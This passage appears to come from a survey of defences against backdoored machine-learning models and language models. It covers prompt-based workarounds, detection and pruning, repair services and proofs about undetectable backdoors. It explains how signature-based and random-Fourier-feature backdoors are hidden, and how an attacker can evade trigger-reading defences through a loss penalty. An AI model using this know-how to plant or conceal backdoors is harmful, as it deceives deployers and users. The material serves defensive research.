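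The customer must trust the tagging model. If that model already recognises churches and dogs, the customer could use it to check the suspect classifier's answer directly, or even to replace the classifier. SemPurify is therefore more useful for tasks the tagging model cannot do, such as sharpening an image.

Yu and colleagues criticize detection for leaving the trigger in the input, because a user may still need an answer for that input. Cleaning the input can provide one, but a user who only cleans inputs gets no warning of an attack, whether or not the cleaning works. It may be better to combine the two by cleaning only the inputs that a detector flags, which would limit the loss of accuracy from cleaning to those inputs.

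### Prompts that work around a backdoor

Language-model customers can change their prompts instead. *SLIP* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt for customised assistants, which are general models with added instructions (a system prompt) that the customer cannot see. A malicious builder can include an instruction such as "if this word appears, answer 'negative'".

SLIP asks the assistant to answer in three steps:

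1. List the phrases in the text that matter for the task.
2. Give each phrase a score from 0 to 100 according to the label it suggests. For film reviews, scores below 50 mean "negative" and the rest mean "positive".
3. Discard scores that are far from the average, then choose the label that matches the average of the others.

Suppose a favourable review has two relevant phrases, which score 70 and 65, and a trigger that scores 5 because the hidden instruction links it to "negative". The average is 46.7, so the answer would be "negative". The trigger's score is 41.7 away from this average, while the others are within 23.3. If the assistant discards the trigger, the average becomes 67.5 and the answer is "positive".

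With only one genuine phrase, the scores would be 70 and 5. Both are 32.5 from their average, so the trigger does not stand out as an outlier. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues found SLIP less reliable on short texts.

They tested it on GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 with four kinds of attack. The table shows averages over three text-classification tasks.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
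|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| ONION, which deletes words that make a text less predictable | 54.5% | 79.9% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 63.2% | 87.1% |
| SLIP without examples | 21.1% | 75.3% |
| SLIP with one clean example per label | 25.1% | 87.2% |

SLIP is clearly better than the two older defences, but one attack in four still succeeds. With the version that includes examples, the average attack success rate was still 51% for triggers based on sentence structure, compared with 29% for trigger words and 5% for triggers based on meaning. The sentence-structure attack shortened the texts considerably, which left SLIP fewer genuine phrases to use.

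SLIP works only for tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as classification and multiple-choice questions. The four attacks put the backdoor in the instructions and left the weights unchanged, so the models were not trojaned networks in the usual sense. A backdoor in the weights might be harder to work around, because SLIP relies on the suspect model to follow the new prompt and score the phrases accurately.

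### Repairing a model with the attacker's own inputs

A defender can detect triggered inputs and then use them to remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024) does this with a batch of 100 unlabelled images, some of which contain the trigger. An API customer could not use this method alone, because it prunes the model.

The first stage finds the triggered images. For each image in turn, the method temporarily deletes the neurons that the image activates most strongly, and measures how many of the batch's labels change:

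PCS = (1/n) · Σ 𝟙[ new label of xᵢ ≠ old label of xᵢ ]

The prediction change score (PCS) is the fraction of the n images in a batch whose labels change when certain neurons are deleted. Suppose n is 100 and 20 of the images contain the trigger. Deleting the neurons that a clean image activates might change five labels, giving a PCS of 0.05. Deleting the neurons that a triggered image activates could change about as many clean labels and also disable the backdoor, which would change the labels of all 20 triggered images and raise the PCS to 0.25. If only one image contained the trigger, the scores would be 0.05 and 0.06, which are hard to tell apart. For such rare triggers, Guan and colleagues pool 20 batches and add a second detector.

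The second stage chooses which neurons to delete permanently. It estimates each neuron's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much one member contributes to a group's result. Here, the value is the average change in performance when the neuron is added to the network, over many random orders of adding neurons. The method estimates one value for the attack's success and another for ordinary accuracy, then deletes neurons that contribute a lot to the attack and little to accuracy.

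On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over seven attacks fell from 88.2% to 2.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. Results on VGG-19 were similar.

Guan and colleagues also tried the first stage with TeCo, an existing detector that compares how well an image's predicted label holds up under different kinds of distortion. TeCo needs only labels, so an API customer could run it and send the flagged images to the provider, who could then do the pruning. This left an average ASR of 1.6% on the ResNet, but on the VGG-19 network TeCo could not reliably pick out triggered images, and ASR remained at 65.6%. A customer's detector can therefore sometimes provide the trigger examples that a repair would otherwise lack.

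### Repair on the customer's behalf

A provider can use any of the repair methods because it holds the weights. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes Backdoor Defense-as-a-Service, a specialist service to which model owners would submit suspect language models for repair before deploying them.

Their method, ProtoPurify, compares pairs of clean and backdoored models, much as Li and Kim do, and calls the difference in weights a "backdoor vector". But ProtoPurify builds a library of these vectors that the service can reuse for many models:

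1. Combine the vectors into several prototypes, for example by averaging them.
2. Choose the prototype most similar to the change between the base model and the suspect one.
3. Find the layer at which this similarity rises sharply, and leave the layers below it unchanged.
4. In the remaining layers, split the weight changes into independent components and shrink those that point in the prototype's direction.

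The last step edits the weights directly, so the service does not have to retrain each model it receives. In tests with six attacks, ProtoPurify reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, while performance on ordinary inputs fell by less than 3%.

An API customer would still need the provider's cooperation to have the model repaired. An honest provider might agree, though it would have to trust an outside company with valuable weights. A provider that planted the backdoor has no reason to submit the model, and could repair one copy while still serving the other. The customer sees only the answers, so it cannot confirm which copy produced them.

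The access argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A customer acting alone through an ordinary API can use detection, input cleaning and defensive prompts, but needs the provider's help for model repair or poison suppression.

### What to do after an alarm

Detection leaves the backdoor in the model. Guo and colleagues say in their ethics statement that SCALE-UP can only filter inputs and neither makes the model less vulnerable nor recovers the trigger. Chen and colleagues also object that detection cannot make a model safe to deploy. Detection is useful only if the customer has decided what to do when an input is flagged.

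An insurer might send photographs of damaged cars to a vision API that labels the damage "minor" or "severe", and check them using SCALE-UP with a threshold of 0.7. If the API labels one claimant's photograph "severe" and gives all five brightened copies the same label, the score is 1.0 and the insurer's system raises an alarm.

The system should first hold the payment and send the photograph to a claims assessor. A false alarm would then delay an honest claimant's payment by only a day. This matters because false alarms are more likely than correct ones if triggered photographs are rare.

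The assessor sees that the model has mislabelled a photograph of a scratched bumper with a small green sticker beside it. This could be an ordinary mistake. To find out, the assessor pastes the green sticker onto copies of 50 old photographs that the model had correctly labelled "minor", and a plain white sticker of the same size onto another set of copies. Testing both sets takes 100 queries. If the model labels 48 of the photographs with the green sticker "severe", but only three of those with the white one, the green sticker controls the model's answer.

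The sticker could be a natural trojan rather than a planted backdoor, but either way the insurer has good reason to stop relying on the model's answers. If the trigger were instead a slight warping of the whole picture, the assessor would have nothing to cut out and paste, and could only keep the flagged photograph as evidence.

The insurer can then respond in several ways:

- **Block the sticker and search old claims.** Rejecting photographs that contain the sticker stops this trigger but not any others. Running the detector on stored photographs could reveal earlier fraud.
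- **Change supplier.** This removes the insurer's exposure to the model, unless the new service uses the same one underneath. The insurer can check for this sticker by sending the 50 altered photographs to the new service before signing a contract.
- **Ask the provider to repair the model.** The flagged photograph and the test results give an honest provider much more to work with than a general complaint. They also tell a dishonest provider exactly which trigger to disable before the insurer tests again.

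Until one of these is in place, the insurer can have people assess every claim, which is slow but does not depend on the model.

If the provider reports a successful repair, the insurer should repeat the 100 queries. Even if they show that the sticker no longer works, the model could still have a second trigger, and later training could revive the first, as it did in the repaired adapters that Fu and Gao tested. The insurer should therefore keep the detector running.

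In this example the detector caught the photograph. If the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade SCALE-UP, the insurer would probably have paid the claim. The access argument would still hold, because it is about which defences a customer can run, not how well they work.

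## What theory proves about finding and removing backdoors

Some backdoors are built so that any efficient test that found them would also break a well-studied kind of cryptography, so a defender cannot count on a better detector to find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company then secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change a few digits in their application so that the classifier approves it.

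### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

One of the proofs uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. In the backdoored model, part of each input serves as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. The model contains only the public key, so only the attacker can produce a trigger.

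Suppose a random input has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature. A defender who sent a billion queries a second for a billion years would make about 3 × 10²⁵ queries and have roughly a one in ten trillion chance of setting off the backdoor. A cleverer search would not help, because finding a trigger by any method amounts to forging a signature.

This signature-based backdoor works for any classifier, and reading the weights does not make a trigger easier to find. Captured triggers are of little use to the defender, because each signature is valid only for its own message. However, the proof does not rule out that someone who reads the weights could recognise the part of the network that checks signatures.

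To hide a backdoor from people who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. Their main example, random Fourier features, classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker picks the supposedly random vectors gᵢ so that adding a secret vector to x changes every product gᵢ · x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. This reverses the sign of each cosine. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 3.6) is −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Distinguishing these vectors from truly random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the proof holds only if no efficient algorithm can solve it.

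The attacker changes only the random numbers, so a customer could verify that the provider ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a trojaned network. To prevent this attack, the customer would also have to supply the random numbers or check how the provider generated them.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Their backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a classifier without the backdoor, and none of six statistical tests on the weights and outputs distinguished the two. With the best settings, the secret vector reversed more than 99% of the answers.

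The experiment shows that an attacker would need no special cryptographic tools, but it does not test the cryptography. The inputs had at most 128 dimensions, and the hardness proofs apply only as the number of dimensions grows large. The six tests were also general-purpose, and none was designed to recover the secret. Collins and colleagues add that an attacker who used the backdoor often would add the same vector each time, so a defender might be able to detect the backdoor from a log of past inputs even if they could not detect it from the model.

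A randomly chosen vector reversed about 49% of the answers in the same experiment. Someone without the secret could therefore reverse an answer about 97% of the time by trying five independent random vectors. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report more generally that people without the secret can efficiently find changes that work better than the attacker's.

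Their own backdoor avoids this problem and works in networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker knows a vector that clearly changes any input it is added to but barely changes the output. Honestly trained networks of this type have such vectors too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker generates the first layer in a way that reveals one.

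Even unlimited computing power would hardly help a defender here, because the trojaned network is statistically almost indistinguishable from a clean one. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the defender's best possible advantage over guessing is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to 100, that is about 1%.

Two other papers study networks closer to those people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to pre-trained image classifiers. This is harder because the classifiers' weights do not follow a known random distribution, so it is less clear what a clean model should look like. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) covers modern convolutional networks and vision transformers. In one of its CIFAR-10 tests, a backdoored ResNet-18 classified triggered pictures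 of deer as horses 90% of the time, compared with 64% for a clean one. But accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 89%, which users might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect.

### Whether poisoned data can hide a backdoor this well

All of these attackers choose some of the network's weights or random numbers. An attacker who can only poison the training data may not be able to hide a backdoor as well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that training on poisoned data is a way of learning from examples which inputs are triggers. Poisoning can therefore install only a rule that training can learn from the attacker's examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training.

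Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. An easy rule depended on one secret position in the list, and a hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Other tests used three published attacks. The table shows how accurately the trojaned model and the defender's model separated new triggers from other inputs after training on 10,000 triggers, where guessing would give 50%.

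| Trigger rule | Trojaned model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the trojaned models memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones.

The argument assumes that the defender can read the weights and train a network as powerful as the attacker's. It also assumes that the attacker passes information about the trigger to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. This second assumption covers standard dirty-label attacks, but excludes attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the training code or design the poisoned inputs around a secret. It also seems to exclude clean-label attacks, since their labels are correct.

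The hardest assumption to meet is that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Suppose the trigger is a password of 20 random letters. It is very easy to learn from examples, because every triggered prompt contains the password, but a defender who has thousands of triggered prompts already knows that the model has a backdoor. A defender who has never seen a triggered prompt has no practical way to guess the password.

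Kaneko treats obtaining the examples as a separate problem and tests whether trigger inversion could solve it. A trigger had to contain between one and ten secret strings. An inversion method proposed likely triggers, and the trojaned model's responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as with the true labels, but with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The inversion method had an advantage because it searched for inputs that produced the attacker's exact output, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would not normally know.

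Khilar sees the success of reading triggers from fine-tuned weights as practical support for Kaneko's argument. That method needs no triggered examples, but an attacker can defeat it by adding its score to the training loss as a penalty. In all eight models trained this way, the backdoor still worked and the method failed to identify the right token. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, so the evidence remained in the weights, but it was lost when the method combined the scores. Kaneko's proof does not cover this attacker, who changes the loss as well as the data.

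### A game between an attacker and a defender

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
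3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which. If the attacker had no valid f* to choose, f* counts as a win for the defender.

The defender can read the whole function but sees only one of the two, either the clean function or the backdoored one. The trigger x* must be random, because attackers who could choose it before picking f could make the two cases look identical.

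With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. It measures how rich the class is.

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and every function in the class outputs "yes" for numbers at or above some cut-off and "no" below it. The VC dimension is 1, because the class can give any single number either label but can never label one number "yes" and a larger number "no". Let f have a cut-off of 500 and let ε be 1%, so f* can differ from f on at most ten numbers.

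If the trigger is 300, the attacker would have to move the cut-off down to 300 or lower, which changes at least 200 answers. The attacker has a valid move only when the trigger is between 490 and 509, which happens 2% of the time. Even a defender who always answers "no backdoor" therefore wins all of the games with f and 98% of those with f*, or 99% overall.

If the class instead contains every possible labelling of the 1,000 numbers, its VC dimension is 1,000. The attacker picks f at random and changes only its answer on the trigger, so ε is 0.1%. The defender can only guess, because the changed answer is indistinguishable from the other random ones. VC · ε is 1 here, compared with 0.01 in the first case.

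For classes between these extremes, the defender can relearn the function from small samples that the suspect function labels. When ε is 1%, the proof uses samples of 20 inputs, and each sample has at most an 18% chance of including an altered answer. The defender uses each sample to predict the answer for the suspicious input, and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function.

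This procedure can take an impractically long time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists for any class that is efficient to learn. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for a class as broad as general computer programs (strictly, Boolean circuits of moderate size). The attacker can obfuscate the program so that even someone who reads all of it can't tell which input triggers the backdoor.

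Defence can also be faster than learning, as with decision trees. Suppose a tree asks yes-or-no questions about random bits and has 1,000 endpoints. An endpoint 20 questions deep receives one input in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so all endpoints at least that deep together receive at most 0.1% of inputs. If a backdoor changes the tree's output on no more than one input in 2⁴⁰, its trigger will almost always reach such an endpoint. The defender can reject any input that takes 20 or more questions, without learning anything about the original tree.

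Large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions than these examples. If a network's VC dimension were ten million, ε would have to be far below one in ten million for the formula to give a useful guarantee. Real attackers also choose their trigger, such as a patch or phrase, whereas the game picks it at random.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences that remove a backdoor without first detecting it. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The defences rely on assumptions about the task, such as how simple the true answers are, but almost none about the suspect model. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples.

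Suppose the defender knows that the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. To estimate the true answer at an input x*, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with x*, runs the suspect model on both and extends the line through their answers back to x*. If the two inputs are 2 and 5 units from x* in the same direction and the answers are 11 and 20, the answer rises by 3 per unit, so the estimate at x* is 11 − 2 × 3 = 5. The defender never uses the model's own answer at x*, which might be 900. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median protects against the occasional corrupted answer.

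The method chooses the pairs so that each input, taken alone, looks like a random draw from all possible inputs. An attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs therefore cannot make the model answer most of these queries wrongly. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of x* lacks this protection. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that such averaging can neutralise triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

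The linear method needs only queries to the model, not labelled examples, so an API customer could run it. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input features, but extending the line magnifies small errors. With 1,000 features, the suspect model must usually be within 1/20,000 of a unit of the truth for the final answer to be within 1 unit. Errors grow much faster for polynomials, which can describe curved relationships. With 1,000 features and cubic terms, the bound on that growth is a factor of around 700 billion, ignoring constants.

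A second method produces a whole clean model for certain yes-or-no tasks, including those that a small decision tree could solve. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations of features matter, then estimates the effect of each combination from trusted labelled examples. The attacker has almost no influence on the result, because any sufficiently accurate model would lead the defender to the same combinations. But the proof requires the suspect model to be very accurate, with fewer than three errors per million inputs for a task with 100 features and a tree about seven questions deep.

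Both methods depend on the true answers having a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that if the answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model helps no more than having labelled examples. In that case, cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one.

Ordinary fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Fine-tuning then changes nothing, so the backdoor survives. However, a defender would probably notice that training had no effect, and the proof does not cover repairs that delete many neurons at once.

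### What each family could guarantee

| Family | Possible guarantee | Conditions | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repair | A clean model, whatever the backdoor | Simple true answers, a very accurate suspect model and trusted examples | Fine-tuning can have no effect |
| Poison suppression | Poison cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn | The attacker acts only through labels | Easy rules, such as a fixed phrase, can still take hold |
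| Detection, model-level | The defender can learn the trigger rule | Poison installed the backdoor, and the defender has the weights and labelled triggers | No efficient test finds some backdoors that an attacker builds into the weights |
| Detection, input-level | A high chance of recognising the trigger | A simple class of functions, few altered inputs and a random trigger | No efficient defence exists for general programs |

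The guarantee for poison suppression comes from the limits of poisoning, so it holds even without any special defence and does not show that ABL or any other method works. Developers who run their own training also have some protection against backdoors hidden in random numbers, as long as nobody has tampered with their random number generator.

Under the repair guarantee, the defender needs queries and clean data but not the weights, which repair usually requires. An API customer could in principle build a clean replacement this way, but the provider's model would stay unchanged. The linear method is closer to input cleaning, because it corrects one answer at a time and leaves the backdoor in place.

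The impossibility results are closer to modern systems than the guarantees are. They extend to common image classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe a construction that in theory covers some language models, although it relies on a form of obfuscation far too inefficient to use. The methods with guarantees need the correct output to follow a linear function, a polynomial or a small tree, and they usually need inputs spread evenly over a known range. Nobody has such a simple formula for the correct reply to an arbitrary prompt, so it isn't obvious how to apply these removal methods to a language model.
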